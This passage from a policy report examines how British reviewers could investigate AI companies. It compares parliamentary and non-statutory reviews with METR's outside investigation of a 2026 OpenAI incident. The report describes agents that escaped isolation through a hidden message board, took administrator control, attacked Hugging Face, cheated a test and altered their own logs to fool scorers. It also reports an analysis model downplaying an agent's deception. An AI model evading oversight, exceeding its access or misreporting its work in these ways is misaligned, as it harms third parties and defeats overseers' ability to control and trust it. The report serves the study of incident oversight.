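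The board's work stopped in January 2025, when the incoming Trump administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies, and never completed the review. No company's refusal to cooperate caused the dismissals. Because the board existed by executive order, the executive could remove all its members at once, and a British minister could do much the same to a non-statutory review.

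### Facebook's refusal in 2018

In March 2018 journalists revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had acquired the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. The Commons committee for digital, culture, media and sport was already investigating disinformation, and its chair, Damian Collins, asked Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to give evidence. Zuckerberg declined and sent the company's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer. Schroepfer answered questions for several hours, but the committee complained that he had not fully answered about 40 of them.

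Zuckerberg kept declining, although he appeared before the US Congress in April and members of the European Parliament in May. Collins threatened to issue him a formal summons the next time he entered Britain. In November, politicians from eight other countries joined the committee for a hearing. Facebook sent a policy executive, Richard Allan, who sat next to an empty chair with Zuckerberg's name in front of it.

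A Commons committee has more formal authority than a non-statutory review because it can order people in Britain to attend or produce papers, but it can do little to punish anyone who refuses. In 2019 the House found Dominic Cummings, the former director of the Vote Leave campaign, in contempt for refusing to appear in the same investigation. It admonished him, and he became the prime minister's chief adviser a few months later. The committee could do even less against a foreign citizen who stayed abroad.

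The committee got Facebook's internal documents by another route. Six4Three, a small American app developer, was suing Facebook in California and had obtained a large set of Facebook emails through the court, which had ordered the parties to keep them confidential. When Six4Three's founder, Ted Kramer, came to London on business in November 2018, Collins sent the Commons serjeant at arms to his hotel with an order to hand them over. Kramer at first refused, but he gave up the documents after officials took him to Parliament and warned him that he could be fined or imprisoned.

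Collins published about 250 pages of documents in December. They showed that Facebook had let selected companies keep access to data about users' friends after restricting it for other developers. Facebook said that Six4Three had chosen the documents to support its side of a lawsuit and that they lacked context. The objection was fair, but Facebook could have answered it by releasing more of the record.

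The committee got its evidence without Facebook's cooperation. An American court had forced Facebook to disclose the emails to Six4Three, and the committee then forced Six4Three's founder to hand them over to MPs. This was possible only because he had brought them to Britain, so it is not a method that others can rely on. It does show that a parliamentary committee can obtain a foreign company's documents when someone carrying them enters the country.

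### The AI companies in October 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta sent representatives when the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited them to a hearing on 13 October 2026. The letters were invitations that asked each company to confirm an appropriate representative within a week, although *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow* (Koopman, 2026) described this as a summons. A year earlier, AI companies had also replied in writing to the Treasury Committee (2025).

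The contrast with 2018 is smaller than it looks. Collins had wanted Facebook's chief executive, whereas the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to less senior people. Koopman lists the invitees as OpenAI's policy chief for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, a senior vice president at Google DeepMind and a regional vice president at Meta. Only OpenAI's invitee, Tom Duff Gordon, was on the committee's witness list, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), and the other three companies put forward someone else, as the invitation allowed. Anthropic's witness was Lord Booth-Smith, its regional head of policy, and Meta's was its vice president for global policy. In 2018 Facebook had sent its chief technology officer, a more technical witness than either.

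The hearing was about policy, and these were sensible people to ask about it. The committee's invitation, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), suggested questions about compulsory testing before release and the risk that competition would erode safety. It also asked whether the companies would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents, including deceptive behaviour by models and signs that human control was failing. To establish what happened in July, an investigator would need to question the engineers who set up and watched the runs. The timetable gave the four companies one hour in total, or about 15 minutes each.

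The companies did not give MPs a common position. In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee's account published the next day, Byrne complained of "disarray among the tech giants" over the rules needed for safety. This is the chair's own judgement, but it suggests that the hearing did not settle how far the companies would accept binding rules, including on incidents. Byrne also said that senior officials had admitted that the government had still not decided how or when to act.

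MPs got a different kind of evidence from former employees, who spoke immediately before the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI, said that he had felt pressure to soften his public statements and that some internal research and forecasts had never been published, according to *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* (Koopman, 2026). Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, described resistance inside the company to calling its technology dangerous, but acknowledged that the culture might have changed since he left in late 2024. The committee put this testimony to the companies the same afternoon, a useful technique for an investigator who cannot compel evidence. It works less well for a recent incident, because most of the people who know about it still work at the company.

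So the hearing is decent evidence that AI companies will turn up when Parliament invites them to discuss policy in public. A minister can infer much less from it about whether they would hand over transcripts and internal messages to a reviewer. Staying away would have looked bad and attending had few downsides, whereas releasing records could expose them to lawsuits. OpenAI did let outside investigators examine the July incident, but on terms it had agreed with them.

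### What a minister can use today

A minister who wanted an AI company's help with a review could try four sources of pressure: its access to the British market, its public contracts, its relationship with AISI, and the threat of legislation. None is as strong as the medicines regulator's power over Bayer.

*Market access* is the weakest at present, because a developer needs no licence to offer a frontier model in Britain, so it cannot lose one. Other laws apply to some uses of AI, but the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the legal position patchy and confused, with no single body coordinating regulation. The government can also depend on developers. Byrne's committee was concerned that developers largely decide for themselves whether the government can test their most powerful systems. A minister's threat to exclude a company would also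 threaten British businesses that use its models, and the company could still sell in other countries.

*Public contracts* are more promising, since the government can write conditions into them. A department buying an AI service could require the supplier to keep logs for a fixed period and to cooperate with any official review of an incident. This would put the supplier in a position similar to Vodafone's. The clause would need careful drafting to cover incidents in a company's own research, like those in summer 2026, which had nothing to do with the service a British department was buying. The government also signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but these are not legally binding. For a company based abroad, the value of British government work is probably too small to outweigh a serious legal risk at home.

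*The relationship with AISI* is valuable to companies because AISI's staff can find dangerous flaws before release, and a company that has worked with them can tell customers and governments so. A developer that refused to help a British review might damage that relationship. But AISI needs access to models to do its job, so it would also lose if a company stopped cooperating. The committee's November report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), notes that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor disclosure of incidents.

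Companies' voluntary promises have not been very dependable either. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported concern among civil society groups that Google DeepMind was failing to keep its commitments on testing and transparency. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reported that by July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, had concluded that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments as their models improved. The highest grade the institute gave was a C+, to Anthropic. These grades are partly a matter of opinion, but a minister planning a review should not assume that companies will keep their earlier promises after an incident.

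*The threat of legislation* is the nearest equivalent to the prospect of converting a review into a statutory inquiry. The government has kept the threat vague. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne in September that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The prime minister, Andy Burnham, was more specific on 30 November, when he set out four principles for AI to a committee of senior MPs. They include rapid incident reporting by developers and checks by independent experts, who might work inside the companies. In the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he presents the principles as the start of a conversation before Britain takes over the G20 presidency, and gives no date for a bill.

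It is also unclear how much the companies fear regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published detailed proposals for regulating frontier AI by mid-July. Burnham, who had consulted the industry directly, said that people in it thought intervention was needed. A company that wants to influence new rules has a reason to be helpful, which a minister could use, but it has less reason to hand over damaging records if it expects much the same rules whatever it does. American companies also have to consider the more powerful US government, which Axios reported had intervened twice in about five weeks to restrict or delay access to frontier models.

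Where a company keeps its people and records affects all four. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a review that became a statutory inquiry could serve notices on much of its staff. Its American parent, Alphabet, might still control some of the records. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in London, but a British policy team is unlikely to hold the logs of a training run in California. For those companies, the threat of turning a review into a statutory inquiry would be convincing only for evidence that their British staff could obtain.

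The government may soon learn how well these pressures work. On 27 November 2026, attackers using AI tools hit computer systems at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. Burnham ordered an urgent investigation into the cause and asked the department for an expert-led review of the lessons, according to the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026). Ministers can order the department to open its own systems to both inquiries. But if the attackers used a commercial model, the company that runs it would hold their account details and prompts, and investigators might have to ask for them.

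## Independence when the investigated company sets the terms

A company that agrees to help an investigator can attach conditions to its help. How much these conditions compromise the investigation depends on who appoints the investigators, pays them, sets the scope, selects the evidence, controls publication, and decides whether to invite them back. In a typical British review, the organisation under investigation makes few of these decisions. OpenAI made or shared almost all of them when it let outsiders examine its July incident, in the fullest outside investigation of an AI incident so far.

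### Who makes these decisions in Britain

When a minister commissions a review of a hospital trust or a police force, the minister chooses the chair, pays for the work and writes the terms of reference. The organisation under review can lobby over the terms, but so can victims' families. The organisation also has little influence over the reviewer's future, since many reviewers are retired judges, bishops or members of the House of Lords, who are unlikely to need its cooperation again. A reviewer who hopes for another public appointment has more reason to please the minister than the organisation.

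That becomes a problem when the minister's own department is under review. In 2018 the Home Office commissioned Wendy Williams, an inspector of constabulary, to examine its treatment of the Windrush generation, long-settled migrants from Commonwealth countries whom officials had wrongly treated as being in Britain illegally. Her 2020 report was highly critical of the Home Office, so a review can criticise the organisation that commissioned it, although Parliament and the press were watching the department closely by then.

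British reviewers are weakest in controlling which evidence they see. Without legal powers to compel disclosure, they generally rely on the organisation to search its own files, as the Hillsborough panel and Strathdee's Essex inquiry did. They can ask for a second search but often cannot tell whether it was complete.

The commissioner usually publishes the report, which gives it some control over the timing and occasionally the content. In 2021 the home secretary, Priti Patel, insisted that officials check the Daniel Morgan report for national security and human rights problems before it was published. The panel objected that this was unnecessary and inconsistent with its independence, but let officials read the report, which came out in full a few weeks later. People criticised in a British report can normally read the relevant passages and respond before publication, a process called Maxwellisation.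 The reviewer has to consider the response but can keep the criticism.

A company that commissions an investigation of itself has much more control over it. In 2012 the Post Office, under pressure from MPs, hired the forensic accounting firm Second Sight to look into complaints about Horizon. The firm's interim report in 2013 described defects in the system but found no evidence, so far, of system-wide problems, and the Post Office used that finding publicly to its advantage. It later refused to give the firm full access to its prosecution files, and in March 2015 it ended the firm's contract, shortly before the final report. Because the Post Office paid the investigators and held the evidence, it could limit their access and dismiss them once the investigation became uncomfortable.

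### The terms OpenAI agreed

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another communicated through an unauthorised message board during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Later that month METR, a non-profit that assesses whether frontier models could cause catastrophic harm, proposed a procedure for investigating such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR thought investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

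METR got considerably less. OpenAI asked it to examine the incident together with Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, and the parties reached an agreement on 29 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR. OpenAI planned to have them on its premises for two days but invited them back twice, which made six days in all. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, sets out the terms in enough detail for readers to judge them.

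METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence. It estimated that this use was worth about $400,000. This is a smaller conflict of interest than it sounds, because the investigators spent the credit on the investigation. But a group without the company's help could have struggled to afford the same analysis.

The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions. Six were close to ones METR had proposed in July: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to conceal their actions, and whether they collaborated. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. This was the question most likely to spread the blame beyond OpenAI, but it was fair, and the answer was largely yes. The test's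 designers estimated that the intended solution was impossible for 30–40% of the target programs, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat.

OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered. It ran from 26 June, when OpenAI said a model had first gained administrator access to the system that later hosted the message board, to 13 July, when the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place. The investigators saw almost nothing from before 7 July. They could not confirm that 26 June was the right start date, because checking it was also out of scope.

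The agreement also excluded:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked;
- the extent of the security compromise;
- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies;
- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how the behaviour had arisen in training, and how to correct it.

A British review of a serious failure would normally treat the first three as central. The Kerslake review, for example, examined how well the emergency response to the Manchester bombing worked. None of the seven questions at OpenAI was about what its staff had known or decided.

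### How three visits changed the findings

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had to ask for data, and at first they worked mainly from transcripts that OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of the intrusion.

| Visit | Transcripts available | State of the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Too uncertain about the data to draw confident conclusions |
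| 5–6 August | About 285 | Clearer on the agents' reasoning, but unsure how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Detailed chronology, main coordinator identified, record tampering found |

During the second visit they found a way to test whether the transcripts were complete:

1. OpenAI had given them a copy of the message board, separately from the transcripts.
2. They drew 100 messages from it at random.
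3. They searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one.
4. If they could not find the author, the agent's transcript was probably missing from the set.

The investigators could trace only three of the fifteen messages about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then used a simple search, whose rules it disclosed, to select about 1,200 transcripts for the investigators, who already had some of them. When the investigators ran the test again, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact actions that produced them and attributed another six to agents in the set. They estimated that the transcripts now covered a little over 90% of what the agents had done on the message board.

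The additional transcripts changed the findings considerably. For example, the investigators had assumed that a term in many of the messages referred to a phase of a joint project, but it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the cheating and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. They also discovered that some agents had tampered with the records of their own actions. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained altered entries. All the alterations they found were small tests, apparently meant to fool an automated scorer, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

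They might easily have published without any of this. On 3 August they had asked OpenAI for broader data but said they would accept the existing set if they could describe its limitations. OpenAI chose the existing set because collecting the rest would take substantially longer. It reversed that decision only after the test had shown how much was missing. OpenAI deserves credit for repeating a test that made its own disclosure look bad and for acting on the result, but the agreement didn't require it to do either.

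British reviewers could use the same technique wherever they have a second record to sample from. In Essex, Strathdee could perhaps have sampled deaths from the national register and checked how many were on the trust's list.

The investigators also depended on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the analysis because many transcripts were far too long for three people to read. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running on the same model. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and in one case played down an agent's deception. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

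The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers who were looking into the incident, about the agents' behaviour and the make-up of the data. The investigators could not run the model responsible for about 95% of the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, including for its own researchers. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented the experiments that METR had said in July were necessary to find the cause.

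### Redaction and the next invitation

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could publish the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other information that was not already public. It removed some figures and some of the background on how the main model had been trained and used, citing intellectual property. It also limited the public report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators had included more than 100 in their private report to OpenAI, so they paraphrased some of the others.

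METR's safeguard is a short statement at the front of the report that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR had used much the same wording in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The statement is useful because the investigators, who have seen the redacted material, decide whether it matters, but it cannot help with evidence they never saw. British reviewers could adopt a similar statement when a department removes passages on security grounds.

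OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Maxwellisation can have similar effects in Britain, but a hospital trust, unlike OpenAI, cannot remove evidence from a draft if the reviewer disagrees.

METR says in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies. The investigators were aware that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They add that they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

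The investigators were honest to admit that they had to think about future invitations, and their concern was not purely selfish. If a harsh report led every developer to refuse outside investigators, the public would know less about the next incident. But readers cannot tell which passages would have been blunter without that concern. A bishop reviewing a hospital trust seldom has to worry about being invited back. Inspectors who return to the same organisation every year are in a position closer to the investigators', although they usually have a legal right to return.

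### OpenAI's report on the same incident

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. OpenAI had seen and commented on the investigators' drafts, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the outside report is 91. OpenAI's report is nevertheless much broader, covering events from May to late July, and it includes several facts that reflect badly on the company.

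On or around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board during ExploitGym. The on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken over the system at administrator level and shut it down. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the breach. The company conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

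The alert of 27 June fell within the dates that the outside investigators could examine, but none of their questions covered it. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why the test continued. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate the significance of the message board at the time. An outside investigator would want to know what the responders had told those leaders and who approved the restart on 7 July.

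The most serious activity on OpenAI's own systems came after the period under investigation. On 19 July, agents gained extensive control over parts of the company's research infrastructure, including its cloud computing cluster. Some ran on a different internal model from the one behind the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI describes this activity in about a page. It had brought in outside advisers, including the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, to check key findings. But CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers, so legal privilege might protect some of what it produced.

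Several of OpenAI's more reassuring claims concern matters that the investigators could not examine. OpenAI called the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of events, but the investigators could not look into whether it was part of a broader pattern. OpenAI also argued that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' actions as unsafe. That may be true, and OpenAI reported some preliminary experiments in support, but the agreement did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards either.

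The two reports also differ on matters that both teams examined. OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. The outside investigators found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. Hiding the answers more securely would therefore not have removed that motive.

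OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering attempts it had observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors, but METR found altered entries in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. The two teams may have meant different logs or different kinds of tampering, since METR found no case in which an agent had successfully rewritten earlier entries. Readers cannot resolve this from the two reports. Forlini also noted that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it had given the agents and did not respond when she asked about them.

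### How independent was it?

Critics thought the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow, especially given what agents had done to OpenAI's own systems outside the chosen dates. Some argued that no other industry would call an investigation independent if the company being investigated could redact the report and decide whether to invite the investigators again. On this view, OpenAI got credit for openness without much scrutiny. A few thought the investigators should have withdrawn once it was clear that the message boards had started before the period they could properly examine.

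In their defence, the investigators argue that their access was early and unusually deep. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises the full report, lists the exclusions and still calls the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI let outsiders in while its own inquiry was still running and gave them over a thousand transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. It also raised the limits on how fast they could use its models, which let them analyse the material in a few days.

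If the investigators had withdrawn, the public would have had only OpenAI's version, with a different account of the agents' motive and a more comforting one of the tampering. But the critics are right that the published terms fall well short of what people usually expect from an independent investigation, so it would be more accurate to call the result an independent analysis of evidence that OpenAI agreed to share.

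| Decision | Typical British review | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Strong: a minister or public body chooses the reviewer | Weak: OpenAI chose whom to ask |
| Payment | Strong: the commissioner pays | Fairly strong: no fee, but about $400,000 of free model use |
| Scope | Fairly strong: the commissioner sets it | Weak: agreed with OpenAI, which set the dates |
| Evidence | Weak: the organisation searches its own files | Mixed: OpenAI supplied the data, but the investigators could test much of it |
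| Publication | Fairly strong: usually in full, though the commissioner controls the timing | Weak: OpenAI could redact anything not already public |
| Future access | Strong: the reviewer seldom needs another invitation | Weak: OpenAI decides |

The British scores are for reviews in which the commissioner is separate from the organisation under review. When a department reviews itself, its scores for appointment, scope and publication drop closer to OpenAI's. The AI investigation did better on evidence than many British reviews have, because the investigators could check the transcripts against the message board.

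A minister could improve most of the weak scores without a new law by choosing the investigators, writing the questions and paying for the work. The company would still decide whether to give the investigators access and what information to provide, and it might refuse a scope that OpenAI's agreement would have excluded. But the refusal would be public, and the minister could say which questions the company had declined to answer.

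### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has a longer-running relationship with Anthropic, which publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR reviews parts of these reports with access to non-public material. These reviews are routine assessments rather than incident investigations, but they show how the right to redact works over several publications.

A reviewer who depends on a company's consent can still disagree with that company. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

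In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a later risk report, from August, for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to consider the risk low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But they judged its evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

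Someone who read only the public version could therefore have formed too favourable a view of Anthropic's monitoring. The reviewers could correct that impression, but the public still had to trust them. The reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues reported that the process had not changed any of their conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for that restraint, but a reviewer cannot count on a company to show it after a serious incident, when the findings might affect a lawsuit.

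The terms then improved. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to check its safety practices and report incidents. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic also gave them office space and equipment, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

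The arrangement has a clear advantage over OpenAI's because Anthropic agreed to the access before anyone knew what the next incident would be, so it could not design the terms to limit embarrassment from a particular incident. Evaluators who already know the company's systems could also start on the first day, while the logs were still recent.

Anthropic kept control over the published evidence even after it lost its veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on extensive access to non-public data. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not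 discuss, although some of the redacted material was hard to describe without revealing it.

That is a reasonable commercial concern, and a British reviewer with access to trade secrets would have to respect it too. But as evaluators see more of a company's internal work, more of their evidence is likely to be confidential, so readers have to take more of the conclusions on trust. This matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, which outside experts now cannot debate.

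The conclusions were only partly favourable to Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough to be trusted in this way. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, pointed to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that auditor independence rules would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic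 are decent evidence that it does not simply approve whatever the company writes, but they do not answer the point about authority. Amodei compared the embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks do not have the power to remove their supervisors that Gyges says Anthropic has over METR.

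## Confidential interviews and the protection of witnesses

An investigator who has secured good terms from a company still needs its staff to talk. British reviewers often reassure witnesses by telling them that an interview is confidential, but the word covers four different protections:

- *Anonymity* hides the witness's name.
- *A private hearing* keeps the press, the public and sometimes the employer out of the room.
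- *A promise not to publish* covers the recording, the transcript or the notes.
- *Legal protection from disclosure* stops other people, such as the parties to a lawsuit, from obtaining what the witness said.

A non-statutory reviewer can promise witnesses anonymity but cannot give them legal protection, because the reviewer's promises do not bind anyone else. Anonymity is probably the hardest promise to keep, because colleagues can often identify a witness from what the witness said. If four engineers were on call on the night of an incident, a manager who reads the report will have a good idea which of them complained.

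### Who can override a reviewer's promise

Courts are the main threat to confidentiality. Someone suing in England can ask the court to order a person outside the case to hand over documents. The applicant must show that the documents are likely to help one side or harm the other, and that the court needs them to decide the case fairly or to save costs. The judge will consider a promise of confidentiality but does not have to uphold it. The police can also ask a judge for confidential records during a criminal investigation.

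Freedom of information law poses a smaller risk. Its specific exemption for inquiry documents covers only statutory inquiries, so a department holding the records of a non-statutory review must rely on more general exemptions, chiefly those for personal data and information given in confidence. These often allow the department to withhold the records. In 2026 the First-tier Tribunal allowed a Welsh health board to withhold papers relating to its investigation of a complaint, partly on those grounds. But a witness cannot know at the time of the interview how an official or tribunal will treat a later request for the records.

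A witness who accuses a named manager of ignoring a warning could also face a defamation claim. English law generally protects people who honestly give information to someone with a proper interest in receiving it, and a reviewer would normally qualify. This protection is weaker than that under the Inquiries Act because it fails if the witness acted with malice. An honest witness would probably win, but might first have to pay a lawyer to defend the claim.

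### How Bill Kirkup interviewed people at Morecambe Bay

In September 2013 the health secretary asked Dr Bill Kirkup, who had served on the Hillsborough panel, to investigate deaths in the maternity unit at Furness General Hospital in Cumbria. *The Report of the Morecambe Bay Investigation* (Kirkup, 2015) drew on 15,280 documents from 22 organisations and interviews with 118 people, none of whom Kirkup had the power to compel to attend.

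The team read the documents first and used them to choose whom to interview. The Morecambe Bay Investigation's *Interview protocol* then set the following rules:

1. Interviewees learned in advance what the panel would ask about and got at least a week's notice of the date.
2. They could bring a friend, union official or lawyer, who could not speak for them or comment.
3. Bereaved families could watch or listen to a recording later, but the press could not attend.
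4. Observers left the room when the panel needed to discuss sensitive information about a particular patient or member of staff.
5. Each interviewee could check the transcript and add to it.

The protocol even avoided the words "witness" and "evidence", to make the process feel less like a trial.

These interviews were private, but not anonymous or permanently secret. The Morecambe Bay Investigation listed the following week's interviewees on its website, and later added short summaries of what most of them had discussed. The protocol warned that the records would go to the Department of Health, where anyone could request them under freedom of information law. The department later published 110 of them, with redactions, in *Morecambe Bay Investigation* (2016). People evidently talked anyway, so a review may not need to promise much secrecy if it is clear about the rules and keeps journalists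 and opposing lawyers out of the interviews.

Kirkup found 20 significant or major failures of care, associated with the deaths of three mothers and 16 babies. He judged that different care would have been expected to save one of the mothers and 11 of the babies. He described a group of midwives known as "the musketeers" who closed ranks against criticism, and found that someone had circulated model answers to staff before an inquest. He concluded that, on the balance of probability, there had been some conscious suppression of a critical report the trust had commissioned.

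The report does not separate interview evidence from documentary evidence. Kirkup noted that an earlier outside investigation had missed some important points because it used only written statements and clinical records. This is decent evidence for interviewing people, but it doesn't show that privacy made them franker.

Nearly everyone Kirkup asked eventually agreed to an interview, although some took a lot of persuading, arguing that the events were too long ago or that others knew more. The protocol reminded doctors and nurses that their professional codes required cooperation, and told former staff that an NHS pension carried the same responsibility. Similar reminders did not bring enough ward staff forward in Essex, whereas Kirkup's interviewees included many managers and regulators. AI engineers have no equivalent professional code or public pension that a reviewer could cite.

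### The healthcare investigators before their statute

The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB) is the best British test of whether confidentiality needs a statute. The government set it up in April 2016, partly in response to Morecambe Bay, and it began investigating the following year. It aimed to explain why patients had come to harm, without blaming anyone. Aviation investigators do this with a safe space, in which the law largely stops other people from obtaining what witnesses tell investigators or using it against the witnesses. HSIB borrowed this approach but had no such law to support it.

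The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch had still launched 26 investigations by December 2018, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *The Government response to the Report of the Joint Committee* (2018). Enough clinicians were therefore willing to talk to investigators who could only promise them confidentiality.

A court case tested that promise in 2023. A boy born in Sheffield in 2020 had collapsed about an hour after birth and suffered severe brain damage. His parents said they had asked the midwives several times to check him, but the hospital, relying on the midwives' accounts, said the parents had raised no concern. The family's lawyers wanted the interviews HSIB had held a few weeks after the birth, because they were probably the earliest accounts available.

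HSIB refused to hand over the interview transcripts, arguing that clinicians would be less willing to help in future. The judge, Master Brown, ordered it to do so within 21 days. Fieldfisher's *Landmark court order requires HSSIB to disclose confidential interviews*, an account by the family's solicitors, reports that he set a very high bar for such applications, limiting them to material central to a dispute. This case met that bar because the trial might depend on whose memory was right.

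The midwives had received conflicting information about confidentiality. Fieldfisher notes that HSIB described information shared with it as "confidential and protected by law" on its website, but warned in its guidance for interviewees that a court could order disclosure. The interviews were also part of HSIB's separate programme of about 1,000 maternity investigations a year, and the government had said in 2018 that this programme did not operate as a safe space. A reviewer interviewing AI engineers should explain the exceptions to confidentiality in the invitation, before the engineers decide whether to talk.

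In its commentary *Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB) ordered to disclose transcripts of interviews* (2023), the law firm Clyde & Co predicted that more people would apply for disclosure and that investigators would be less confident when reassuring staff about confidentiality. Both effects are fairly likely, but the family also had a strong claim to know what the midwives had first said.

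### What changed in October 2023

Parliament had already decided to replace HSIB before that ruling. Ministers argued in 2018 that staff would contribute more fully and frankly under legal protection, and cited the record of the air, rail and marine investigators. The health minister gave a similar reason in Hansard's *Health and Care Bill (Sixteenth sitting)* (2021).

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) started work on 1 October 2023. Section 122 of the *Health and Care Act 2022* bans it from disclosing "protected material", which covers almost anything it holds for an investigation, and section 124 makes it a crime to break the ban knowingly or recklessly. HSSIB's *Sharing information* lists four exceptions: serious safety risks, the needs of an investigation, the prosecution of certain offences, and an order of the High Court. A judge can therefore still order an interview's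 release, but must start from Parliament's ban rather than an investigator's promise. MPs also debated whether coroners should be able to require protected material (Hansard, 2021), but HSSIB's current exceptions do not include coroners.

HSSIB can also compel people to cooperate, and obstructing its investigators is an offence, but it prefers to work by consent. The MDU Journal's *Safe spaces and the Health Services Safety Investigations Body*, published by an organisation that defends doctors in legal disputes, argues that the safe space depends on the power to compel. This is a fair bargain, because people who have to answer questions deserve some protection from the consequences. Compulsion may also help nervous witnesses, who can tell colleagues they had no choice.

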